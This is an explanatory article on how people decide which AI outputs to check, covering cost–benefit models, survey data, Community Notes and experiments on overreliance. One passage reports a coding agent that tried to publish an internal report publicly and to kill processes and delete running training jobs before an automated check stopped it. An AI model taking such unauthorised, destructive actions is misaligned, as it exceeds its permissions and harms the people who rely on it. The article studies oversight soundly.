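# How human overseers decide which AI outputs to verify and which to accept

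## What checking an AI output involves

Human oversight of AI output means judging whether something an AI system produced is right and safe to use. An overseer is anyone who does this, such as a person reading a chatbot's answer, a rater paid to score answers, a programmer reviewing code, or someone who approves the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer). AI systems produce text and code much faster than people can verify them, so overseers have to choose what to check. They mostly choose quickly and without any explicit rule.

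### Three claims in one answer

Suppose a town planner asks a chatbot whether a lower speed limit would make the town's streets safer. The chatbot quotes a sentence from a transport ministry report, with a link. It also calculates, from crash and traffic counts the planner uploaded, that injuries per kilometre driven fell 18% in a district that tried the lower limit. It concludes that, according to most research, lower limits work only where the town also redesigns the street.

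Checking cost is the time, effort or money that one check takes. The planner can check the quotation in about a minute by opening the link and searching for the sentence. Checking the 18% takes perhaps half an hour with a spreadsheet. Checking the claim about the research could take weeks, because the planner would have to find the studies, read them and decide which ones to believe. Even a simple web search can cost a noticeable amount where mobile data is expensive. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where data is expensive and networks are uneven. Of the users who complained of weak signal or slow loading, 80.7% said they cross-checked answers, compared with 87.2% of the others. The gap could easily be chance, but the researchers suggest a plausible explanation, which is that looking something up needs the same unreliable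 connection.

A check can also miss an error. Detection probability is the chance that a check reveals an error that is there. It is close to 1 for an invented quotation, since the sentence is either in the report or not, though a quick search would not reveal that a genuine sentence was quoted out of context. Recomputing the 18% will reveal an arithmetic mistake, but not a badly chosen baseline year if the planner chooses the same one. When checking the research, a planner who reads ten studies out of two hundred may happen to pick ten that agree with the chatbot.

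Checkability covers how easily and how reliably an overseer can find out whether a claim is true. The two don't always go together. For example, asking the same chatbot whether it is sure takes little effort but may reveal almost nothing.

The planner also has an opinion of the chatbot before reading its answer. Source trust is the overseer's belief about how often the source is right, held before looking at the particular claim. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found in an experiment that participants' existing trust in chatbots was a better predictor of whether they checked an answer than the other measured factors were.

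The planner can check each claim, accept it unchecked, or withhold. Withholding means not accepting an unchecked claim, but not declaring it false either. In a memo to the town council, that could mean leaving out the sentence about the research or marking it as unconfirmed. Withholding takes little effort and keeps errors out of the memo as surely as a perfect check would, but it also keeps out true claims. Which option is best depends roughly on how the effort a check takes compares with the loss it is likely to prevent.

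### Where the choice arises

Reading a chatbot's answer is the most familiar setting. The harm from an error falls on the reader and anyone they pass the answer to, and it varies enormously with the topic. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 US chatbot users where it would be important to know that a chatbot was unsure of its answer. 79% rated this important for health advice, 77% for legal matters, 59% for everyday needs such as recipes, and 42% for games and role-play. Most (81%) also said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days.

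In a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work that came from relying on it too much (cited in Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

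Paid raters never act on the answers they judge. Developers use their ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Raters usually see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate any given answer. They then score the original model's answers with the reward model and adjust the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come only from human preferences, this training favours true answers only to the extent that raters can recognise them.

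A rating error in this setting doesn't affect the rater, but it may seriously harm later users. If a rater prefers a confident, false claim about a body of research to an honest admission that the evidence is mixed, training pushes the model slightly towards confident claims in conversations the rater will never see. One bad rating does little harm, and random mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that most raters make in the same direction do not. We should expect such shared mistakes when nobody can check a claim in the time available. Withholding judgment is also harder here, because a rater who has to pick one of two answers cannot decline unless the form offers an option such as "cannot tell".

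Unlike the planner, programmers who review AI-written code can run it. An error that makes a test fail takes some time to debug. Silent errors, which no test, warning or visible failure reveals, are more harmful. For example, code might round certain payments the wrong way or leave a database open to intruders, and nobody would notice until a customer or an attacker did.

Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, reports from its own survey that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, while 48% say they always check it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). Sonar calls this a trust gap, but it may be less serious than it sounds, since a developer can have some doubts about a throwaway script and still be right not to spend an hour checking it. Skipping the check on payment code would be worrying, and the two percentages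 do not distinguish between these cases.

An overseer who approves an agent's actions has to decide before they happen, and some actions can't be undone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two near misses inside the company with Claude Code, its coding agent. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand running units of software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked both. Ordinarily the last barrier is a person reading a permission prompt, and Claude Code users approve 97% of those prompts.

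That number is not as bad as it looks, because most of the commands are probably harmless and should be approved. Anthropic also published it while arguing that its own automated check should replace the prompts. Better evidence comes from cases where somebody knows in advance which actions are bad. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%).

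Part of the problem may be that outputs are hard to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that an approval prompt shows a command but not what the command will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, and the overseer would have to read the script to find out. Of the 290 reports the paper analyses, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this. Eighty reports, including some of those 31, involved users who had set the agent to run without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

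### What people say they do

Most people who use AI say they check its output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 with an open question about whether, why and how they checked results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least some of the time and 24% said they checked rarely or not at all. Those who did not check often said the task was unimportant or they had come to trust the tool. Others thought checking defeated the purpose, including one who wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick".

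Totals in other samples are similar or higher. In the Kenyan and Nigerian sample, 84.6% of 411 users reported cross-checking. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users, also in May 2025. Of these, 94.7% said they verified some but not all of the time, and 39 said they never did.

The figures for people who *always* check vary much more. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 38% of those who used AI said they always verified, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 13% of usable answers contained an "always". Warren and colleagues found 14 people in 1,000 (1.4%). Different samples could explain some of this variation, but differences in the questions probably explain more. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, including discussing the topic with an expert and comparing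 several chatbots, and hardly anyone does all of that every time, whereas people answering a general question about verifying can decide for themselves what counts.

A broad definition of verification can produce high reported rates. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of students who used AI on an assignment reported at least one method of verification, but the list of methods included "manual reasoning", so thinking the answer over counted. The same person can also verify less in some settings than in others. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), students reported no verification in 32.6% of cases on team assignments, 25.2 percentage points more than on individual ones. The figure was 61.4% on the first team project.

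People also misremember what they did, or give the answer that sounds responsible, and Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) warns of this in its own data on clicking through to sources. In a six-country survey from mid-2025, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links in them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses browsing records from 900 US adults, who clicked such a link in 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because one is a share of people and the other a share of visits, and a person can check a claim without clicking the link. Still, it is hard to believe that a third of users click often if clicks are that rare. Self-reports are not always so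 far off. In the experiment behind *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), logs of participants' clicks and searches matched the pattern in their own accounts.

The questions in these surveys are about a person's habits, not particular claims, so even accurate answers would not show which claims people check. A planner who opens every link but never recomputes a figure or looks into a claim about the research can truthfully say they check AI output, and so can a colleague who skips the links and spends a week on the research.

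Of the surveys, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) comes closest to the level of individual claims. It asked which kinds of output people always verify. Factual content came first (68.0%), followed by numbers (51.6%), work-related output (47.7%) and creative ideas (36.6%). But these categories group output by subject matter, so "factual content" includes both the linked quotation, which takes a minute to check, and the claim about the research, which takes weeks.

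Two details from the surveys suggest that the missing information matters. Some of the people who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verified also admitted to relying on AI summaries uncritically. Checking a summary thoroughly means reading the text it was supposed to save you from reading, and these respondents may not have thought of a summary as a claim at all. In 11% of the usable answers that Kelley and colleagues collected, people said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. As the researchers note, that trigger fails when the reader does not spot any of the errors. Those readers also cannot report the failure in a survey, because they never learn of it.

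### Checking less and accepting too much

Under-scrutiny means checking a claim less than its risk warrants and accepting it anyway. To establish it, we need evidence that overseers accept hard-to-check claims too readily, as well as evidence that they check them less. For example, a planner who doesn't look into the research behind a claim, and therefore leaves it out of a memo, has checked less but hasn't accepted the claim. If the planner includes it because it sounded right, they have done both.

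The two questions also need different evidence. Researchers studying what people check need records of which claims those people opened, recomputed or looked up. Finding out whether people accept too much requires claims whose truth the researchers already know, so that they can measure the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that overseers judge to be right. Accepting wrong output is called overreliance, and it can happen even when someone checks. A planner can spend the half hour on the spreadsheet, repeat the chatbot's mistake about the baseline year, and send the 18% to the council with more confidence than before.

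## When a check is worth its cost

Five quantities determine whether an overseer should check a claim, accept it unchecked or withhold acceptance. Let e be the probability that the claim is false, B the benefit of accepting it if it is true, L the loss from accepting it if it is false, c the effort of checking it, and d the probability that a check detects the error if the claim is false. B, L and c need a common unit, so suppose the planner measures all three in minutes of their own time.

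### The rule for a single claim

If the planner accepts the claim unchecked, they gain B with probability 1 − e and lose L with probability e, for an average of (1 − e)B − eL. Withholding the claim brings 0. If the planner checks, a true claim still brings B, and a false one causes the loss L only if the check misses the error, which happens with probability 1 − d. Checking therefore brings (1 − e)B − e(1 − d)L − c on average. This assumes that the planner drops any claim they find to be false and never mistakes a true claim for a false one.

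Subtracting the value of accepting from the value of checking leaves a short condition. Checking beats accepting when

e × d × L > c.

A check is worth its cost when the loss it prevents on average is greater than that cost. Checks on hard claims are less likely to meet this condition because they cost more and are more likely to miss an error.

Suppose the planner gains 20 minutes by accepting a true claim and loses 100 by accepting a false one. The quotation from the ministry report is easy to check. Opening the link and reading around the sentence takes 2 minutes and, if the quotation is wrong, reveals the error 90% of the time. The claim about the research is harder. The planner won't spend weeks on it but could skim abstracts for 8 minutes, which would reveal a false claim 30% of the time.

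| Claim | Accept | Check | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 10% likely to be wrong | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| Hard, 10% likely to be wrong | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Easy, 20% likely to be wrong | −4 | 12 | 0 |
| Hard, 20% likely to be wrong | −4 | −6 | 0 |

If the quotation and the research claim each have a 10% chance of being wrong, checking the quotation takes 2 minutes and prevents an average loss of 9, while skimming abstracts to check the research claim takes 8 minutes and prevents an average loss of only 3. A rational planner therefore checks the quotation and accepts the research claim unchecked. At 20%, the planner should still check the quotation but leave the research claim out of the memo, because using it would lose time on average with or without a check.

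With these stakes, skimming the abstracts is not the best option at any error probability e. Accepting is better than withholding when e is below B/(B + L), which is one in six here. A check is most useful at exactly that point, where accepting and withholding are equally good, but even there eight minutes of skimming prevent a loss of only 5. Checking the quotation is the best option when e is between about 2% and 60%.

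Higher stakes don't necessarily change this. If accepting a false claim wasted 1,000 minutes instead of 100, the planner would switch from accepting to withholding at an error probability of about 2%, and the skim would still be worth less than 6 minutes at best. The planner can avoid the whole loss without checking by leaving the claim out, so a check can add only the chance to use a true claim. A hard check becomes worthwhile when the planner badly needs the claim (a large B). The usual advice to check more when an error would do more harm therefore applies mainly to people who have to use the claim or can check it easily, while others should withhold more.

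Checking hard claims less is therefore not in itself a mistake, but failing to withhold them can be. A planner who includes the research claim in the memo because it isn't worth checking is right at 10% but loses 4 minutes per claim at 20%.

### How long to keep looking

Real checks have no fixed length. The planner could skim abstracts for eight minutes or an hour, and would probably find less with each extra minute. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this with a formula from search theory, in which the chance that an error stays hidden falls exponentially with the time spent looking. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, 37% of errors remain hidden after five minutes and 14% after ten.

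The worker in this model always uses the AI's draft in the end. They should keep checking it until the probability that it contains an undetected error falls to a threshold. The threshold is the average time needed to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost later to a missed error and the time needed to repair a found one. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 later, the threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the probability that a draft contains an error is below the threshold to begin with, the worker should not check at all.

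The threshold does not depend on how good the AI is. As the model improves, overseers therefore spend less time checking but miss just as many errors, until the model is so accurate that they stop checking. The rate of missed errors stays exactly constant because of the exponential formula, and Lijo finds that it drifts under other assumptions about how detection improves with time.

Under the same formula, hard claims can warrant less checking time than easy ones or more, depending on how often drafts are wrong. Suppose an error takes an hour to find on average instead of five minutes, which raises the threshold to about 10%. If one draft in ten is wrong, the worker should spend 12 minutes on an easy draft and none on a hard one. If one in five is wrong, the worker should spend 16 minutes on an easy draft and 41 on a hard one, and would still miss an error in 10% of the hard drafts. So the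 time people spend on a claim is a poor measure of how well they have checked it.

People do seem to make roughly this trade-off. As Lijo notes, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

### Why small differences in skill change so much

Many overseers could also do the task themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses the probability x of handing the task to an AI and the effort s, from 0 to 1, to spend checking the result. (The paper uses d for x, but d already means detection probability here.) The detection probability φ(s) is zero without effort and rises with it, but with diminishing returns, because a little effort finds the obvious errors and the rest take more work. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

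Let p_w and p_a be the probabilities that the worker and the AI get the task right, b the worker's benefit from success, ℓ their loss from failure, C_w the cost of doing the task by hand and C_v(s) the cost of checking. Huang and colleagues define the verification surplus, the net gain from checking the AI's work, as

(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ)p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s).

This has the same form as the rule for a single claim. The AI's error probability, 1 − p_a, corresponds to e, and φ(s) corresponds to d. The expression in square brackets is what the worker gains by redoing a failed task, so it replaces L. But here the worker can adjust the effort, and picks the level that maximizes the surplus.

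To decide whether to use the AI at all, the worker adds this surplus to the gain from handing the task over blindly. Blind delegation saves the effort of manual work, C_w, but loses (b + ℓ)(p_w − p_a) if the AI is less reliable than the worker. (The AI costs nothing in this example.) The worker hands over all of the work if the total is positive and none of it if the total is negative, because each additional share changes the worker's payoff by the same amount. Small differences between workers can therefore lead one to delegate everything and another to delegate nothing.

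In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, with a benefit of 8 from success and a loss of 6 from failure. Handing the task over without checking therefore lowers the expected payoff, before effort is counted, by (8 + 6) × 0.10 = 1.4. A slow worker, who needs 2 units of effort to do the task, still gains by handing it over. A fast worker, who needs only 1, would lose 0.4 and will use the AI only if checking can make up the difference. Checking ability ranges from 0 to 1 in the model. A fast worker rated 0.35 does everything by hand, while one rated 0.36 hands over everything and checks it with about three quarters of full effort, which catches only 35% of the AI's errors.

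Workers who are poor at checking do the whole task manually if it takes them less than 1.4 units of effort. Above that threshold, they switch straight to blind delegation, handing over the whole task and checking nothing.

Moving from blind to checked delegation is more gradual. The slow worker starts checking at a rating of about 0.17, and by 0.25 the best level of effort has risen from 0 to 0.44. But Huang and colleagues also try a detection curve on which a little effort finds almost nothing, and in that case checking also starts with a jump in effort. Hard claims may well follow this kind of curve. The planner learns very little from reading one study out of two hundred, so it could make sense to read many or none.

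The switch is abrupt partly because the researchers assume that handing over the second half of the work is as easy as handing over the first. When they add a cost that grows with the share of work delegated, some workers delegate only part of it and the switch becomes smoother.

### When the worker and the institution disagree

A worker's employer may want much more checking than the worker does, even when neither has miscalculated or trusts the AI too much. In the same example, the employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure, and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. For a slow worker with a checking ability of 0.15, checking isn't worth the effort, so they accept whatever the AI produces. The employer would want them to check with full effort, even though this would catch only 23% of the errors. Doing so would leave the worker about 0.3 worse off and the employer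 about 1.2 better off.

Paid raters are an extreme case because L is close to zero for them. A check that takes real effort therefore fails the test unless the developer rewards accuracy or the rater cares about it. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for the effort of checking makes more of them check. This works only if the institution can observe the effort, and the institution pays even when the worker finds nothing.

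A better AI can leave the institution worse off. Suppose a fast worker needs 1 unit of effort to do the task and can barely check the AI's output. With the 65% AI, this worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating without checking lowers the worker's payoff from success by only 0.7 and saves the full unit of effort, so the worker hands over everything. The worker is then 0.3 better off, but the success rate falls to 70% and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. In this example, any AI with a success rate between roughly 68% and 74% leaves the institution worse off than the 65% AI did. Above that range, the institution gains even though nobody is checking.

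These numbers illustrate a mechanism, but there is little evidence that it operates in real workplaces. Huang and colleagues show how one could fit the model to data from a clinician who read 38 X-ray cases. The clinician got every diagnosis right in 17 cases (44.7%) alone and in 15 (39.5%) with the AI. The AI alone did so in 14 (36.8%). This looks like the loss of quality the model predicts, but the counts are small, so the estimate that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors depends on a single case. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

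### Complacency and the optimal rate of checking

Automation researchers studied a similar problem long before chatbots. Pilots and plant operators can't watch every instrument all the time, so they look at each one now and then. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for working out how long a supervisor should wait between looks. The supervisor estimates in advance how much the new information will improve their decisions. The single-claim rule rests on the same idea, although an instrument reading goes out of date and a claim the planner has verified usually doesn't.

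Researchers often call operators complacent when they trust an automated system and monitor it too little. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures alone do not show complacency, because an operator may have been rightly looking at something else at the time, and even the best possible monitoring schedule will miss some failures. To diagnose complacency, researchers have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's further point that the label blames operators for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

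Their argument also applies to AI output. A planner who follows the single-claim rule at an error probability of 10% will accept every hard claim, and one in ten of those will be false. This counts as overreliance, but no other policy would have served the planner better. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and the user's best choice is to accept its answers unchecked. The user still scores 0.15 on a measure of overreliance that counts a wrong answer as 1 and a partly right one as a half. Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, which is how much worse a choice was than the best one available given the true probabilities.

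Comparing people's monitoring with an optimal benchmark can change the conclusion about whether they are complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied such a benchmark to earlier data from a flight simulation in which participants had several tasks, one of them automated. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made them less efficient as they got used to a system that rarely failed.

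People can also err by looking too often. In an experiment reported in *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants predicted a randomly varying signal and paid for each look at it. They tended to avoid long gaps between looks even when long gaps were best. The task was abstract, so we can't infer much about people reading chatbot answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that every departure from the optimum is neglect.

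An optimal benchmark is only as good as the costs it assumes. In the flight-simulation model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the single-claim rule, checking becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. Two researchers who assumed different costs could disagree about whether the same operator was complacent. For AI output, L is also often a guess, because the planner may have little idea how much a false sentence in a memo will cost the town.

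### What the models leave out

To apply the single-claim rule, overseers need to know e, but they usually don't, and they learn it slowly if they rarely check. In Biswas's simulation, users learn the AI's true quality only by verifying its answers, while unchecked use gives them a weaker and overly optimistic signal. Biswas builds this in as an assumption, but it is plausible because an unchecked answer with a silent error looks just like a correct one.

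Underestimating an AI's error rate does more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes that the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but ends up 33.5 minutes worse off once the additional errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes. Lijo also tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer that checked the figures in AI-written briefs. Compared with when it had the true error rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief when told that the rate was a tenth of the real one. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of those briefs, and in none when it had the true rate. Since the prompt spelled out the costs, this result is better evidence about the arithmetic than about how people behave.

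An overseer has to check many outputs to establish that an AI is reliable enough to leave unchecked. Lijo calculates that an overseer would need 352 consecutive error-free drafts of the same kind to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. That assumes an audit finds every error. If it finds only 30% of them, as with the planner's skim of the abstracts, the overseer would need almost 1,200 clean audits. The overseer therefore knows least about the error rate for claims that are hard to check, and even a long run of clean audits is weak evidence that those claims were correct.

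This gives overseers a reason to check some claims that fail the single-claim test. Suppose the planner thinks the error probability of hard claims is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. Accepting all of them gains an average of 2 minutes per claim. If the planner knew which figure was right, they could accept the claims at 10% and withhold them at 20%, raising the average gain to 4 minutes. Over a thousand claims, that adds 2,000 minutes, enough time for many eight-minute checks that look wasteful when considered individually.

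Checks can also lead the overseer to reject a true claim. If skimming abstracts did this one time in ten, checking the hard claim at an error probability of 10% would be worth 1.2 minutes instead of 3. Huang and colleagues leave such mistakes out of their model, and they removed from the X-ray data the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician appeared to overrule a correct AI.

Time for checking is also limited, so checking one claim can mean leaving others unchecked. Suppose accepting a hard claim gains the planner 100 minutes if it is true and loses 100 if it is false, and the claim is 40% likely to be wrong. Considered alone, it is worth the eight-minute check, which yields an average gain of 24 minutes, compared with 20 for accepting the claim unchecked. But if the planner has only eight minutes left, they could instead check four easy claims that are each 10% likely to be wrong. That would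 prevent an average loss of 36 minutes, compared with 12 for the hard claim. When time is short, then, even hard claims that are worth checking tend to be the lowest priority. Huang and colleagues examine a time limit on a single task and find that it pushes some workers who are poor at checking into blind delegation, because they no longer have time to do the task by hand.

Finally, in all these models, the AI's error rate does not depend on what overseers check. If errors become concentrated where checks are rare, accepting hard claims can stop being sensible without any visible sign. A planner who began accepting them when the error probability was 10%, and never checked again, would not notice if it rose to 20%. Each acceptance would then lose 4 minutes on average instead of gaining 8.

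## How the difficulty of checking changes what people check

Under the single-claim rule, overseers should check hard claims less often than easy ones and withhold the hard ones when errors are common. Few researchers have recorded which AI claims people check. The most direct field evidence on whether people behave this way comes from a related problem, the correction of misleading posts on social media.

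### Volunteers who correct posts on X

On the social network X (formerly Twitter), volunteers can attach corrections to misleading posts through the Community Notes programme. One volunteer writes a note and others rate how helpful it is. X publishes the note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Volunteers choose which notes to rate, so they can skip any claim that looks hard to check.

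Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines for which volunteers had proposed notes between January 2024 and June 2025. They showed the posts, without the notes, to 382 survey participants in the US, who rated from 1 to 5 how believable each claim was and how difficult it would be to fact-check. Of the posts that participants thought easiest to check, 9.3% had a public note, compared with 5.0% of those they thought hardest.

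Volunteers wrote about as many notes for hard claims as for easy ones, but fewer people rated them. Each one-point increase in difficulty was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings for a post's top note, which received 69 on average. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid hard claims rather than rating them and disagreeing. They are probably mostly right. However, in one of their analyses, each extra point of difficulty was associated with 9% fewer "helpful" ratings but only 4% fewer "not helpful" ones. If raters had simply stayed away, we would expect both to fall by about the same proportion. The difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that notes on hard claims are slightly worse, which would fit with their having fewer links and drawing more complaints about missing key points.

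Claims that were harder to check also tended to be more believable. On average, participants rated the easiest posts 1.7 out of 5 for believability and the hardest 2.8. Posts that were both believable and hard to check made up 22% of the sample, and only 4.6% of them received a public note, compared with 10.5% of easy posts. Believability doesn't account for the whole difference. Among the claims that participants found least believable, 9.4% of the easy ones received a note, compared with 5.9% of the hard ones.

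If hard claims were more often true, volunteers would be right to leave them alone. To test whether they were, the researchers gave every post to an AI fact-checker with web search (GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 for the uncertain cases). It judged 18% of the easy posts, 15% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones to be true, with no significant trend. But the fact-checker was less confident about the harder posts and took longer over them, so it may have had the same difficulty as the people. If it also made more mistakes on them, it could have missed a real difference.

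The measure of difficulty is also weak. Participants guessed how hard a claim would be to check without trying to check it, and two people who rated the same post barely agreed (the intraclass correlation was 0.075, where 1 is perfect agreement). This noise is unlikely to have produced the result, because random disagreement usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, and the relationship got stronger when the researchers averaged the two ratings for each post. But the study is correlational, and hard posts may differ from easy ones in ways the researchers did not measure. Their main analysis controlled only for likes, reposts and the number of followers.

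This setting also differs from AI oversight in that the posts came from social media accounts, not from a chatbot that the volunteers had chosen to consult. The number of ratings doesn't show how many checks volunteers made, since a volunteer can rate a note without checking anything, or spend ten minutes on a claim and give up without leaving a rating. Volunteers lose almost nothing if a false claim stays up, so the single-claim rule predicts that they will skip the claims that are hard to check, as it does for paid raters.

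A volunteer may skip a claim without accepting it, and may well disbelieve it. The harm comes from X's default, which leaves a post uncorrected until enough people have rated a note. A false claim that volunteers skipped therefore looks the same to readers as a true one. Any oversight process that releases outputs unless somebody objects will have this problem.

### What makes people decide to check

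Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026), in *What do people want to fact-check?*, asked people to submit any statements they were unsure about to an AI fact-checker. The final sample contained 2,473 statements from 457 people. A language model sorted the statements by the kind of evidence they needed. Public records or direct observation could settle 64.3% of them, and another 14.3% required expert interpretation. No evidence could settle the remaining 21.4%, which included moral judgments and speculative predictions.

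This may not be a preference for easy claims, even though it looks like one. To establish a preference, we would need to know what people were unsure about and did not submit. If about two thirds of people's everyday doubts concern things they could look up, these participants submitted a fair sample of their doubts. The tool also removed most of the usual reason to avoid hard claims, since a claim about the causes of inflation takes no more effort to type in than one about the height of a building. A fifth of the statements were impossible to verify, which suggests that many people don't think about whether a claim can be checked before they ask.

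Ghafouri and colleagues also report that individuals ranged widely across topics but kept to claims of similar verifiability. Most of that contrast seems to be an artefact of the measure. The maximum variety score increases with the number of categories, and they used seven categories for topic but only three for verifiability. As a share of the maximum possible score, variety in verifiability was almost as high as variety in topic.

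People give other reasons for checking. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% of respondents said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they only fact-checked answers that seemed obviously false. But suspicion doesn't reliably lead people to errors. In the baseline condition of the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, participants did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. They did so only when the interface showed certain kinds of information about the AI's uncertainty. In one such condition, participants averaged 0.34 web searches when the AI was wrong and 0.16 when it was right.

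People seem to realise that some answers are harder to verify than others. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports a small pilot in which 19 of 22 participants thought they could verify the AI's output on simple problems, and 15 still thought so on difficult ones. Participants were judging their own ability and may have overestimated it.

### Mazes and biographies

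In experiments, researchers can directly vary how hard checking is and plant wrong answers. Two earlier experimental papers, which used simple prediction tools rather than chatbots, seem at first to contradict each other.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Participants could check it by tracing a route through the maze, which took little effort on a 10 × 10 grid and a lot on a 50 × 50 grid.

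When participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong exits on medium mazes than on easy ones. The researchers then added an explanation by highlighting the route that the AI proposed. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following the route. The highlighting made no detectable difference on easy and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, where it saved the most work.

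Other versions kept the maze the same size but changed how much effort checking took. Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which they had to map onto the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In the version that made errors most obvious, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong exits.

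Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for a correct exit from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits working with the suggestion alone, or fewer credits working with an explanation as well. They gave up more credits when the explanation saved them more effort in checking, about 19 more for highlighted routes than for written directions and about 17 more on medium mazes than on easy ones.

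These results fit the single-claim rule well, so they don't show that people were making a mistake. Participants had to choose an exit, which meant either accepting the suggestion or working on the maze. When a suggestion is wrong 20% of the time, a perfect check raises the average bonus by 0.2 cents if the bonus is 1 cent and by 10 cents if it is 50. At the studies' standard pay of 20 cents a minute, a perfect check was worth about half a second of work at the low bonus and 30 seconds at the high one. Accepting every suggested exit was therefore a sensible use of time at the low bonus.

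Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied difficulty that comes from ambiguity. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist, and showed them answers from an AI that was right about 74% of the time. Each biography took about the same effort, but some fitted several professions. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. Participants agreed with the AI's wrong answers much more often on the difficult biographies.

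Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. On easy biographies, this group accepted fewer wrong predictions than the group without explanations. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies this group accepted slightly more wrong predictions than the other.

So highlighting helped when mazes were hard but when biographies were easy, probably because the two kinds of highlighting give people different information. Anyone who follows a line through a maze can see it cross a wall, even if they could never have solved the maze. The highlighted words in a biography show why the AI chose "surgeon", but only a reader who can already tell surgeons from physicians can judge whether the reason was good. In terms of the single-claim rule, the line through the maze reduces the effort of a check that would have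 worked anyway, while the highlighted words do little to raise the low detection probability of carefully reading an ambiguous biography.

A chatbot's link to the exact sentence in the ministry report works like the line through the maze. An explanation of how the chatbot arrived at its claim about the research works more like the highlighted words, because the planner doesn't know which studies the chatbot should have mentioned. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it seem more authoritative. It describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less overreliance.

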